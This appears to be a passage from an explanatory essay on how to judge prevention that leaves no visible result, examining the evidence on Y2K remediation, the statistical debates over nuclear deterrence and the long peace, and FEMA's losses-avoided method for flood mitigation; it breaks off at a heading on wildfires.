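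Late repairs are harder to assess because the two sides disagree about the facts. Quiggin writes that Eastern European countries made little or no additional effort in the second half of 1999. The Senate committee believed that late starters had done a great deal. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council, testified that nearly all of the more than 170 countries at a United Nations meeting in June 1999 had begun a serious national effort. Stuart Umpleby, of George Washington University, notes that software projects that start late normally finish late, so the late starters' success needs explaining. He gives several reasons, including that embedded systems were less of a problem than people had thought and that operators shut down a great deal of equipment over the rollover.

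Countries that did not prepare may also have depended less on computers. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, an explainer from early 2000, points out that Paraguay's water and electric systems were largely manual. This can explain why Paraguay had few failures, but not why Italy did, since Italy had plenty of computers. If Italy had half as many computers per person as the United States and left them unrepaired, it should have had half as many failures per person as the United States would have had without repairs, not close to none. Quiggin adds that countries with older machines should have suffered more, since the two-digit dates were in old code.

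Defenders also say that Italy spent more than critics assume. The International Y2K Cooperation Center divided each country's spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough stand-in for its number of computers, and got $195 per line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $2 in Bulgaria. Martyn Thomas's extract from the center's report shows that these figures are for 1999, with $34 billion for the United States. IDC, which supplied the spending data, put the American total at $134 billion, or nearly $780 per line. Because Italy started late, 1999 probably accounts for a much larger share of Italy's total, so the gap in total spending per line was probably far wider than two to one.

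Finally, many organizations kept their failures quiet. On the center's website, 32 countries, including Australia, Britain, Canada and Germany, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said some people abroad had admitted problems and later denied them out of embarrassment, according to Deseret News. The committee's list of incidents in Italy includes failed court computers in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari that erased its data for 1999, and trouble in 20 small town governments. The committee couldn't verify each item or confirm that Y2K had caused it.

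Such silence distorts any count of small failures. Deseret News reports problems at 15 percent of small businesses in France and 5 percent of private firms in Britain, where the government had campaigned harder. The difference may be an effect of preparation, or it may only reflect who answered the question and how. But no government could have hidden a national blackout or a week without banking, so the absence of disasters in unprepared countries is much firmer evidence than the absence of glitches.

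### Evidence from single systems

Comparisons between countries mix all of these influences together. Tests on single machines avoid most of them. Martyn Thomas lists some of the faults that engineers found by setting clocks forward or inspecting equipment before 2000:

- The launch equipment of Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have worked.
- The computers at a Swedish nuclear reactor could not recognize the date and shut the reactor down.
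- At a Chrysler assembly plant in Michigan, the security system let nobody in or out.
- The US Coast Guard found errors that would have cost ships their steering control.
- About 10 percent of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999.

Most of these stories come from the organizations themselves or from news reports, and Thomas had sold Y2K services. The first report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, warned that rumors of massive test failures often turned out to be gross misstatements, and that companies worried about their image played down real problems. Still, too many specific cases come from too many places for the fault to have been imaginary.

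The harm such faults would have done if left alone is less clear. A reactor that shuts down has gone into a safe state, as Quiggin expected well-designed systems to do. Chrysler's guards could have forced a door open. But if a missile failed as an aircraft approached, there would be no time to repair it.

The food company Kraft published a count of its faulty controllers, which is more useful than a list of alarming cases. It tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates. Of those, three (4 percent) had a problem with the year 2000, or 0.4 percent of all the controllers tested. Kraft still considered every controller critical, because a production line that might be undercooking food has to stop.

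Anderson's study of Cambridge University covers a wider range of systems. The university had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, whose equipment included hospital devices, particle accelerators, door locks and payroll computers. Most systems were fine. The others fell into five groups: systems that needed only a new date typed in, systems whose errors didn't matter to their users, instruments that researchers had built and could fix at leisure, systems whose suppliers had delivered patches, and systems that the university had to replace. Anderson found nothing in the last group that would have caused a catastrophe if nobody had noticed it before January. For example, if an electronic door lock failed, a locksmith could fit a metal one in half an hour.

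Anderson concluded that if the university had done nothing, it "would not have been much worse off". This strongly supports fix on failure, and he published it before he knew what would happen in January. He was not looking for reassurance, since in July 1998 he had put the chance of Y2K doing no measurable damage to the economy at only 20 percent. But his conclusion excludes the machines that suppliers had patched because they expected customers to sue them otherwise, and these included all the major capital equipment with a Y2K fault. His study therefore shows how little one university gained from its own checking, not what would have happened if nobody had prepared. He also remained worried about banks, whose central systems he knew from his earlier work.

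*Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?* describes the closest thing to an experiment in two sentences. An American state left three of its computers unrepaired, and all three shut down when they reached January 1, 2000. The article doesn't name the state or explain what the computers did, how officials chose them, or how long it took to restart them. Even if officials had picked the three at random, the result would be compatible with a failure rate as low as 37 percent, at which all three would fail about 5 percent of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). If they picked machines they knew were faulty, the result shows only that the fault had the effect programmers had predicted.

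The Senate committee's list of incidents contains better, though unplanned, comparisons. Some merchants did not install a free upgrade to CyberCash's payment software, and their customers' cards were charged twice. A small trucking firm in Portland skipped an upgrade to its accounting program and lost access to all its accounts. In Kazakhstan, air conditioning and elevators failed in government buildings where nobody had installed the manufacturer's upgrade. In each case, users of the same product got different results depending on whether they had prepared. Those who had not prepared could mostly fix the problems by upgrading in January.

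### Three separate questions

People who argue about whether Y2K was a hoax usually treat three questions as one: whether the fault was real, whether repairing critical systems was worth the money, and whether checking everything was worth the money.

The fault was real. Tests, unrepaired machines and skipped upgrades all show it, and Quiggin doesn't deny it.

Repairing critical systems was probably worth the money, although nobody has calculated the net benefit. The comparison with Italy doesn't test this, because Italians repaired critical systems too, if less thoroughly than outsiders wanted. The best evidence comes from systems where a failure is dangerous or hard to notice. Nine British hospitals used a program called PathLAN, which from January 2000 miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk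 were told that they needed no further testing. The error was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. Fix on failure works only if someone notices the failure, which was difficult here because the wrong results looked plausible.

In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin accepted that repairs made sense for systems that needed correct dates. One reader, who had written software for medical laboratories, replied that his team had found faults that could have affected services for millions of patients. Quiggin answered that this confirmed his point. He objected to treating every office as if it were a laboratory, down to checking whether the microwave ovens were compliant.

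The evidence mostly favors Quiggin on whether it was necessary to check everything. Small firms, schools and Cambridge's departments could cope with nearly all the faults they had, and Italy managed by repairing only critical systems. Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, defends the wider effort in *Y2K aftermath*. Guenier says that those who did little were lucky, like someone without fire insurance whose house does not burn down. Luck may explain one firm's escape, but if each of 100 unprepared firms independently had a 5 percent chance of a serious failure, the chance that all of them would escape is only 0.6 percent. When many unprepared firms escape, it is more likely that they were never in much danger or that somebody else had protected them. Guenier concedes that the bug may have been less of a threat than it seemed and that companies may have spent too much.

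Wide checking also did some damage. A faulty repair cut off all of the Pentagon's satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. An Australian utility rushed to install a replacement system and could no longer bill its customers accurately, and the state government had to rescue it. One benefit of the checking was that many organizations made their first full list of the systems they depended on. Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor who had served on Y2K technical committees, told Slate that 80 to 90 percent of the money was well spent. His percentages, which are a guess by someone who took part, would still mean that $10 to $20 billion of the American estimate of $100 billion was wasted.

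Nobody knew in 1997 which systems were safe, so some wide checking was necessary, but finding out did not require every organization to check everything. A random sample of 1,000 embedded chips would have contained about 20 faulty ones if 2 percent were going to fail, and almost certainly none if the rate was 0.001 percent. Testers would have needed to sample many types of device and publish their results, and few did. Britain's Medical Devices Agency declined to run a clearing house for test results because it could not verify them, so hundreds of hospitals each wrote to the same manufacturers and received the same evasive answers.

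## Explaining one long record: nuclear deterrence and the absence of great-power war

Researchers studying Y2K could compare thousands of organizations, but those studying nuclear deterrence have only one historical record. Since 1945 no two great powers have fought a war, unless we count Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought each other from 1950 to 1953. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the "long peace" in 1986, and many people credit nuclear weapons for it.

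### Why successful deterrence leaves no cases

Deterring people means convincing them that they would lose more than they would gain from an action. In *Deterrence*, Lebow and Stein (1990) distinguish two kinds. *General deterrence* works when an adversary never seriously considers a military challenge, because the consequences would obviously be bad. *Immediate deterrence* begins once an adversary has made a specific threat. The defender issues a warning, and deterrence succeeds if the adversary calls off the attack.

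Suppose a government masses troops on a neighbor's border, the neighbor's ally sends a fleet, and the troops go home. Historians can study the telegrams and troop movements and argue about whether the fleet caused the withdrawal. Now suppose the government knows about the alliance and therefore never considers invading. That is a bigger success, but it leaves no records to study, so the archives would look the same if the government had never wanted its neighbor's land.

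Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) point out that general deterrence has already failed by the time a crisis breaks out. Judging deterrence only by crises therefore leaves out the cases in which general deterrence prevented one.

### Nuclear weapons, other causes, or luck

Gaddis gave nuclear weapons much of the credit for the long peace, along with things like spy satellites, which let each superpower see what the other was doing. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further in 1981, arguing that leaders can misjudge who will win a conventional war but can hardly misjudge the result of a nuclear one, so a slow spread of the weapons might make the world safer.

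*Perfect Deterrence Theory* identifies a logical gap in this explanation. A state that has just suffered a nuclear attack gains nothing by destroying the attacker, so a rational leader might not retaliate, and a rational attacker would know that. To explain the peace, the classical theory has to assume that leaders are rational when threatened but irrational when they make threats. The usual reply, from the economist Thomas Schelling, is that retaliation doesn't have to be certain. If the harm of losing a nuclear war is 1,000 times the benefit of winning a province, a 1 in 500 chance of retaliation is enough to make the attack a bad bet.

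In a 1988 article, the political scientist John Mueller argued for the "essential irrelevance" of nuclear weapons. He held that the Second World War had already taught leaders how terrible a major war is, and that the United States and the Soviet Union, which had both won it, were fairly content with the result. He compared a nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and another conventional world war to a jump from the fifth, which is less frightening but still enough to deter almost anyone.

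If Mueller is right, rich countries without nuclear weapons should also have stopped fighting each other, and they mostly have. But many were allies under American nuclear protection, so this comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. Another fact that favors Mueller is that the United States and Russia had never fought a war before 1945 either, despite long periods of territorial disputes and little trade (Siverson and Ward 2002, *The Long Peace*).

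The remaining possibility is that the danger never changed and the great powers have been lucky.

People who argue about these explanations often have different counterfactuals in mind. Mueller and Waltz disagree about what would have happened if nobody had ever built nuclear weapons, but a government deciding how many warheads to keep needs to know what would happen if it had fewer. Even if nuclear weapons prevented a third world war, that would not show that 5,000 warheads deter an attack better than 500.

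### The same crises, counted twice

Researchers looked for evidence on deterrence in crises. The political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected cases in which one state threatened another and a third state warned off the state making the threat. They judged that the warning had worked in 34 of 58 cases (59 percent). Lebow and Stein reviewed 67 cases from two versions of the list. According to Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002), they accepted only 10 as genuine tests of deterrence, with at most two successes.

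Huth and Russett agreed with Lebow and Stein that deterrence succeeds when a would-be attacker holds back because of the defender's warning, but they disagreed about how to identify a would-be attacker. Huth and Russett relied on visible behavior, such as threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein replied that governments move troops for many reasons, and they wanted historical evidence that leaders had seriously intended to attack.

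| Crisis | Huth and Russett | Lebow and Stein |
|---|---|---|
| Germany threatens Czechoslovakia, 1938 | Failure | At first a failure and a partial success, later a single failure |
| Soviet Union presses Turkey, 1946 | Genuine case, given Soviet troop movements | Not a case, because the pressure was diplomatic |
| Iraq threatens Kuwait, 1961 | Genuine case | Not a case, because Iraq was probably bluffing |
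| Turkey prepares to invade Cyprus, 1964 | Not on their list | Success for the United States |
| Israel threatens Syria, 1967 | Failure, because Israel attacked in June | Short-lived success for Egypt in May |

The Cyprus case is the only lasting success that Lebow and Stein found. But the United States had threatened only to cut off economic aid to Turkey. Huth and Russett replied that the case didn't fit their definition, because they had limited their study to military threats.

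Both standards of evidence distort the count. Troops that go home after a bluff look the same as troops that a warning stopped, so Huth and Russett probably counted some bluffs as successes. Lebow and Stein's standard probably excludes some real successes, because an attack is good evidence that a leader intended to attack, while a leader who backs down may leave no evidence of intent. Suppose that 20 leaders seriously intend to attack and warnings stop 10 of them. If historians find proof of intent for all 10 who attacked but for only 2 of the 10 who held back, the success rate appears to be 17 percent (2 of 12) instead of 50 percent.

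Huth and Russett (1990) made a related objection in *Testing Deterrence Theory*. They asked how Lebow and Stein could be sure what the attackers had intended, since the documents for a number of crises aren't available.

Fearon thinks both sides also considered too narrow a counterfactual. Without a warning, the threatened state might have handed over territory to avoid a war. A warning that prevents this has achieved something even if nobody was about to attack. In Berlin in 1948, by contrast, the Soviet Union did not invade the western half of the city but did blockade it. Huth and Russett count this as a success because they were studying the use of military force. Alexander George and Richard Smoke, in an earlier study of American deterrence, count it as a failure. A later data set, described in *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, adds compromise as a third outcome.

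### Fearon's selection effect

Better archives would not solve the main problem Fearon identifies. A state decides whether to start a crisis partly by guessing whether the defender will fight. A state that expects a fight will start a crisis only if it badly wants what it is demanding. The crises in which the defender is most committed are therefore also the ones with the most determined challengers.

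In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, 200 small states each have a rival that would like some of their territory. Half have a strong ally whose commitment everyone can see, and the other half have an ally whose commitment is doubtful. In each group, 10 of the 100 rivals are determined and 90 are opportunists who want an easy gain.

| | Strong commitment | Doubtful commitment |
|---|---|---|
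| Opportunists who start a crisis | 0 of 90 | 50 of 90 |
| Determined rivals who start a crisis | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Crises | 10 | 60 |
| Opportunists who attack despite a warning | 0 | 10 |
| Determined rivals who attack despite a warning | 8 | 9 |
| Crises in which the warning works | 2 (20%) | 41 (68%) |
| Attacks per 100 rivals | 8 | 19 |

1. Opportunists stay away from states with strong allies. They would probably have to back down, and leaders who make threats and then back down look weak at home.
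2. Only determined rivals challenge a strong commitment, and they have already allowed for the ally's resistance, so a warning tells them little that is new.
3. Many opportunists challenge the doubtful commitments. When the ally unexpectedly issues a warning, most of them give up.
4. A researcher who studies only the 70 crises finds that warnings work in 20 percent of cases when the commitment is strong and 68 percent when it is doubtful. Strong commitments seem to make deterrence less effective.
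5. A researcher who could see all 200 rivals would find that strong commitments cut attacks from 19 to 8. They did most of this by preventing crises from starting.

A stronger commitment never makes a given rival more likely to attack. Among determined rivals, eight attack when the commitment is strong and nine when it is doubtful. The misleading result arises because the two sets of crises involve different rivals.

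Fearon uses this argument to explain why the two counts differ so much. In the example, warnings work in 43 of 70 crises, or 61 percent. If we discard the crises with doubtful commitments, the success rate falls to 20 percent. By counting only crises with credible threats, Lebow and Stein selected the ones in which deterrence was most likely to fail. They blamed the failures on leaders whose fears and wishes kept them from taking warnings seriously, but rational leaders could have produced the same record.

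He illustrates this with two German decisions. In 1903 Germany used gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela, expecting no American resistance. When President Theodore Roosevelt concentrated the fleet in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings, Germany accepted arbitration, even though it was doubtful he would have gone to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, supported Austria against Serbia while apparently putting the chance of Russian intervention at about one in two. Russia's mobilization was a much more credible threat than Roosevelt's, but Germany did not back down. These cases fit the theory well, but Fearon chose them himself, and the crises differed in many other ways.

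To measure general deterrence, researchers have to include the years in which nothing happened. Huth and Russett, in *General Deterrence between Enduring Rivals*, proposed taking pairs of long-standing rivals and studying when one of them starts a military dispute. This includes the quiet years between disputes. But countries are usually classed as enduring rivals because they have had repeated disputes, so a pair that deterrence kept quiet from the beginning is still left out. Signorino and Tarar (2006) instead used a statistical model in which each state chooses according to what it expects the other to do. The model can represent the selection effect, but its results depend on whether it describes leaders' choices correctly.

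### Comparing pairs of countries

Other researchers include every pair of countries in every year, so they don't have to choose which crises to study. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) used this design to compare pairs of nuclear-armed countries with other pairs. The results seemed to show that pairs without nuclear weapons were about 2.7 million times as likely to go to war. They also showed more disputes and wars when only one side had nuclear weapons.

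Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, gives the counts behind the first result. Nuclear pairs fought no wars in 805 years of observation, while all other pairs fought 62 in about 454,800 years. At the other pairs' average rate, we would expect 0.11 wars in 805 years, and the Poisson formula gives about a 90 percent chance of seeing none. Nuclear pairs' record of peace is almost no evidence of an effect, at least by this comparison.

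The figure of 2.7 million would also mean that an average nuclear pair goes to war about once in 20 billion years, a rate that 805 years of data can't establish.

Bell and Miller (2013) reran Rauchhaus's analysis with his data and code and found that a computational error had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. The data had a problem called *separation*. When a group contains no events, the best-fitting estimate of the effect is infinite, so ordinary software may fail to find an answer or may report a huge, meaningless number.

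*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly more or less likely to fight a war with each other than two states without nuclear weapons. The analysis accounted for each pair's earlier conflicts and used a statistical method designed for separation, which occurs when a variable perfectly predicts an outcome. The paper also pointed out that nuclear powers have other reasons not to fight each other. Most are far apart, and even a conventional war between great powers would be extremely damaging.

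But their result doesn't show that nuclear weapons have no effect. Steward's *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* lists their estimates of how likely pairs of states without nuclear weapons are to fight, compared with nuclear pairs.

| Treatment of the 1999 Kargil War | Estimated ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.6 | 0.09 to 30 |
| Counted as a war | 0.47 | 0.08 to 3.0 |

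India and Pakistan fought the Kargil War soon after both had tested nuclear weapons. The death toll was close to 1,000 battle deaths, the usual threshold for counting a conflict as a war, and according to Steward, a difference of about 100 deaths decides whether Kargil counts. If it is excluded, pairs of nuclear-armed states seem somewhat more peaceful than other pairs, but if it is included, they seem about twice as likely to fight. Even without Kargil, the data are compatible with anything from a 30-fold reduction in wars to an 11-fold increase.

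The method that Bell and Miller used can also mislead. In its simplest form, it adds half an observation to each cell of a table that sorts pairs of countries by whether they had nuclear weapons and whether they fought. Rauchhaus's data contain no wars between nuclear-armed countries, but Beiser-McGrath shows that this adjustment gives nuclear pairs half a war in 806 pair-years, compared with 62.5 wars in about 454,800 pair-years for other pairs. Nuclear pairs then appear about 4.5 times as likely to fight.

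The choice of comparison group is another problem. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) objects that most pairs without nuclear weapons, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have no reason to fight. Including them makes the world without nuclear weapons look more peaceful than it would be for real rivals. Many nuclear pairs, such as France and Britain, have no reason to fight either. The chance of seeing no wars without deterrence therefore depends on how often the real rivals would fight, which nobody knows. Suppose that real rivals account for only 200 of the 805 years. If they would otherwise fight once every 50 years on average, we would expect four wars, and the chance of seeing none would be only 2 percent. If they would otherwise fight once every 500 years, the chance would be 67 percent.

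Governments with dangerous enemies are also more likely to want nuclear weapons, so a simple comparison can make the weapons look like a cause of conflict. Gartzke and Jo (2009) tried to correct for this by modeling which countries acquire them. They found little effect on how often countries get into disputes and concluded that the weapons mainly bring diplomatic influence. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, likewise found little effect on the number of crises between 1945 and 2000, but found that opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to turn to violence. Such corrections depend on accurately modeling which countries acquire the weapons.

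Bailo and Goldsmith tried to build a better comparison for three pairs of countries: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each, they combined several other pairs into a mixture with a similar record of conflict before the weapons arrived, then compared the real pair with the mixture afterwards. They tested the *stability-instability paradox*, the idea that nuclear weapons make a full-scale war less likely but smaller conflicts more likely, because neither side expects the other to escalate. Only one of the three pairs fit the prediction. The method needs a long record from before both sides had the weapons, so it is poorly suited to the United States and the Soviet Union, whose Cold War rivalry was only a few years old when the Soviets tested their first bomb in 1949.

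Nuclear-armed rivals may also fight through proxies. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) added indirect conflicts to the data and found that nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to engage in them. They think earlier studies got mixed results because those studies left out indirect conflicts. If nuclear weapons cause this shift, it is a form of displacement, like hijackers turning to kidnapping. A count of wars between nuclear powers would then overstate how much violence the weapons prevent, since people in other countries die in the indirect conflicts. The pattern could also arise because countries with many enemies both build nuclear weapons and arm each other's opponents.

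### Is the peace longer than chance would produce?

The first question is whether the long peace needs a cause at all. Siverson and Ward quote a calculation by the political scientist Jack Levy, who estimated from the previous five centuries that the chance of 44 years without a great-power war was about 0.5 percent. This implies that such wars had broken out about once every eight years.

The result depends heavily on the period used for comparison. Siverson and Ward list nine wars between major powers from 1816 to 1945, or one every 14 years. At that rate, the chance of 44 years without one is about 5 percent. If we leave out two border wars between Japan and the Soviet Union in 1938 and 1939, the chance rises to about 9 percent. For the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, the chance is about 0.4 percent with the border wars and 1.3 percent without them. These figures don't count the Korean War,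 but starting in 1953, when it ended, raises them only to about 0.6 and 2 percent.

On this evidence, great-power wars have probably become rarer. But Levy's rate over five centuries is higher than the rate after 1816, so the decline may have begun long before nuclear weapons existed. There have also been fewer great powers to fight each other. Siverson and Ward count an average of about 12 pairs of major powers a year from 1947 to 2000, compared with about 20 from 1871 to 1913.

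Siverson and Ward think the long peace was not unusual. They added up the years that each pair of major powers spent at peace and found that 42-year periods of peace were common, with an estimated frequency of about one in three. But their estimate applies to single pairs, and the long peace is remarkable because all the pairs avoided war at the same time. Their method also counts overlapping periods separately, so the 125 years of peace between Britain and France supply 84 of the 881 periods.

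In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested the broader claim that the risk of war between states has fallen since 1945. Using the sizes and dates of such wars from 1823 to 2003, he simulated histories in which the risk never changed. Periods like the one since 1945 were not unusual in these histories. He estimated that the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant.

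This is consistent with the calculation for great powers, because Clauset studied wars between all states, with particular attention to large ones. But anyone who chooses to test great-power war because the record shows that it stopped will exaggerate how surprising its absence is. In a follow-up, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset warns that choosing different conflicts to study, or different ways to measure them, can lead to opposite conclusions about whether war has changed.

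The largest wars make the problem worse, since a few of them cause most of the deaths. In a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb examine violent conflicts over the past 2,000 years, concentrating on those with more than 50,000 deaths. They find that the time since the last big conflict is little help in predicting the next one, and conclude that the risk has not been decreasing. If a war on the scale of the Second World War breaks out once a century on average, the chance of 81 years without one is 44 percent, so a gap that long is weak evidence that the risk has changed.

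Taleb was criticizing the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* argued that violence has declined. Pinker replied that he had described a past decline and had never promised that it would continue. He had also drawn on evidence about murder, torture and other violence besides large wars. The two claims are compatible, because fewer people may have died in wars since 1945 even if the chance of an enormous war hasn't changed. An evaluator of nuclear deterrence needs to know that chance, which Pinker's death counts don't measure.

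Other researchers do find a change. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists studies that date the change to around 1950 or 1965, and gives the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as other possible dates. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found in his 2019 book *Only the Dead* that states used force against each other more readily until the end of the Cold War and less readily afterwards. It would be hard to credit nuclear weapons with a change at that point, because the main rivals had already had them for decades.

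Even a clear break in 1945 would not identify the cause, because the United Nations, American military dominance in the West and fresh memories of the Second World War all date from about the same time as nuclear weapons. Researchers had the same trouble separating the effect of airport searches from that of the other measures against hijacking in early 1973, and they at least had flights in other countries for comparison.

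### Crises between nuclear powers

The closest thing to a test of nuclear deterrence is a crisis that could have become a nuclear war. Steward counts three in which nuclear war was a credible danger: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the Kargil War. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all three was 97 percent. If each had a 1 in 5 chance, it was 51 percent. Avoiding nuclear war in all three is less than twice as likely under the first assumption as under the second, so we can learn little from it about how dangerous the crises were.

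Detailed study of one crisis doesn't necessarily show what held leaders back. Bailo and Goldsmith compare two specialists' explanations for why Indian forces did not cross the line dividing Kashmir during the Kargil War. Paul Kapur quotes India's army chief as saying that political leaders wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly thinks foreign opinion could not have restrained a government that faced an angry public and an election, and he credits Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith don't think the available evidence is enough to choose between the two explanations.

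Risk analysts try to estimate the risk of nuclear war by dividing the path to war into steps. Suppose records show that a serious false alarm reaches a leader once every ten years. False alarms would then cause a nuclear war about once a century if leaders launched missiles in 1 of 10 such cases, but about once every 10,000 years if they launched in 1 of 1,000. Engineers can measure how often warning systems fail, and reducing that rate is useful whichever figure is right. But no leader has ever faced such an alarm and launched, so the probability of a launch remains a guess. In a 2023 report, the US National Academies reviewed methods for analyzing the risk of nuclear war but did not estimate the risk.

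An evaluator would also need to know how bad the remaining wars would be, because nuclear weapons may make war both rarer and deadlier. Suppose that without them there would be a 5 percent chance each year of a great-power war that kills 60 million people, or 3 million expected deaths a year. If the weapons cut the chance to 0.5 percent but a war would then kill 2 billion people, expected deaths would rise to 10 million a year. If the war would instead kill 300 million, expected deaths would fall to 1.5 million a year. So someone who believes that nuclear deterrence has prevented a world war can reasonably doubt that it saves lives on average.

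## Measuring losses avoided when disaster strikes

Strong roofs limit the damage from a hurricane but don't affect whether it comes. When Hurricane Irma reached Florida in September 2017, it hit strong and weak roofs alike, so an evaluator could inspect both afterwards. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, aims to prevent the war itself, so when it succeeds there is no damage to measure.

After a storm, an evaluator can estimate the damage that a measure prevented by modeling what the storm would have done to the protected building without it. The evaluator can also find similar buildings that lacked the measure and see how they fared.

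### The losses-avoided method

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) pays up to 75 percent of the cost of many projects that protect American homes from floods and storms. Some raise a house above flood level. Others are buyouts, in which a government buys a house that floods often and clears the site. According to Wisconsin Emergency Management's *Evaluating Losses Avoided through Acquisition Projects* (2010), FEMA developed its method to find out how well such projects perform in the next disaster.

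*Losses avoided* are the estimated damage without a protective measure minus the damage that occurred with it. The calculation has four steps.

1. Measure how severe the hazard was at the building, such as the depth of the water.
2. Estimate the damage that the building would have suffered without the measure. For floods, engineers use curves that relate the depth of water to the share of a building's value lost.
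3. Record the damage that occurred.
4. Subtract the recorded damage from the estimated damage, and compare the difference with the cost of the measure.

In a hypothetical example, the owner of a $200,000 house spends $60,000 to raise it four feet, and a flood later reaches three feet above the old floor.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Modeled damage to the building if not raised (27% of its value) | $54,000 |
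| Modeled damage to its contents | $20,000 |
| Modeled rent elsewhere during repairs | $8,000 |
| Observed damage to the raised house | $6,000 |
| Losses avoided | $76,000 |
| Cost of raising the house | $60,000 |
| Losses avoided per dollar of cost | $1.27 |

Only the observed damage and the cost come from records. If the surveyor overestimated the depth by a foot, and the unraised house would have suffered $60,000 of damage in all, the return drops to 90 cents per dollar. After a buyout, the house is gone, so the observed damage is zero and the whole estimate comes from the model.

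The return of $1.27 also applies only because the flood came. If such a flood has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year, and we ignore floods of other sizes, the expected saving is $1,520 a year. Over 50 years, with future savings discounted at 3 percent a year, these savings are worth about $39,000 today, or 65 cents per dollar spent. Raising the house was therefore expected to lose money, even though it saved money in this case. An evaluator who wants to know whether to raise more houses needs the 65-cent figure, which can't be calculated without the base rate of floods.

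### Thirteen counties in Iowa

In 2009, FEMA and the State of Iowa applied the method to 379 buildings that local governments in 13 counties had bought out, moved or raised. The projects had cost $23.8 million. The evaluators estimated that the projects had avoided $24.3 million of losses in the floods since their completion, or $1.02 per dollar spent.

The losses avoided slightly exceeded the projects' cost, but that result depends on what counts as a loss. Damage to buildings accounts for $10.7 million of the total, contents for $4.9 million and temporary housing for $1.9 million. The remaining $6.8 million is the value of residents' disrupted time, which the evaluators estimated from lost wages. Without it, the projects avoided only 74 cents in losses per dollar spent.

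Losses avoided per dollar spent range from $3.84 in Scott County to 9 cents in Story County, where $5.1 million spent on 57 buildings had avoided only $461,000 of losses. We can't tell from the ratio alone whether Story County protected the wrong buildings or hasn't had a bad enough flood yet.

FEMA notes that the return will grow with each new flood. But the cost stays fixed while avoided losses accumulate, so even a poor project can pass if the evaluator waits long enough. Evaluators who tend to start work after a great flood will also overstate the average yearly benefit, although stopping the count early leaves out what the projects will save later. This study followed the floods of 2008, which put 85 of Iowa's 99 counties under a federal disaster declaration.

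The evaluators considered 953 buildings but dropped 574 of them (60 percent) for lack of detailed data. Nobody knows whether the dropped buildings did better or worse than the rest.

### Where the ratios of 4, 6 and 11 to 1 come from

Much better-known figures come from the National Institute of Building Sciences, a nonprofit that Congress established. In 2005 it estimated that each dollar of FEMA's mitigation grants saves $4 in future losses, a finding that Congress and the media often cite, according to PreventionWeb's *National Institute of Building Sciences issues new report*. The institute's *Mitigation Saves* (2020) gives later estimates for several kinds of protection.

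| Measure | Benefit | Cost | Overall ratio | Range across hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal mitigation grants | $160 billion | $27 billion | 6:1 | 3:1 to 7:1 |
| Adopting up-to-date building codes | $13 billion a year | $1 billion a year | 11:1 | 6:1 to 12:1 |
| Building beyond the code | $16 billion a year | $4 billion a year | 4:1 | 4:1 to 7:1 |
| Strengthening existing buildings | $2,200 billion | $520 billion | 4:1 | 2:1 to 13:1 |

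(The benefits and costs are rounded, which is why $13 billion and $1 billion don't give exactly 11 to 1.)

The cost of the grants is money the government spent over 23 years, but the benefits are largely simulated. Analysts take the estimated frequency of floods, storms, earthquakes or fires in a place, model the damage with and without the measure, and add up the difference over the years the measure will last. Because most of the disasters in the calculation have not happened, the ratio of 6 to 1 is a forecast. Iowa's $1.02 covers a few years of actual floods, so both figures can be right.

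Forecasts over such long periods depend heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much a future saving is worth today. The National Institute of Building Sciences used a low rate for the grants, the government's cost of borrowing. Suppose a measure saves the same amount every year for 75 years and has a benefit-cost ratio of 6 to 1 at a discount rate of 2 percent. At 7 percent, its ratio would be about 2.2 to 1.

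The earlier study covered only FEMA's grants and the later one covers federal mitigation grants more broadly, so the rise from 4 to 6 doesn't mean that grants have become more effective. Some of the sponsors also had a stake in the results. FEMA paid for the 2005 study of its own grants. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) states that its earlier editions had money from the International Code Council, which writes model building codes, and from an insurance industry institute, while the Department of Housing and Urban Development funded the 2019 edition. This doesn't make the ratios wrong, but a simulation requires many judgments about frequencies, damage and lifetimes, so outsiders should want to compare its results with observed damage.

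### Neighboring houses in a wildfire

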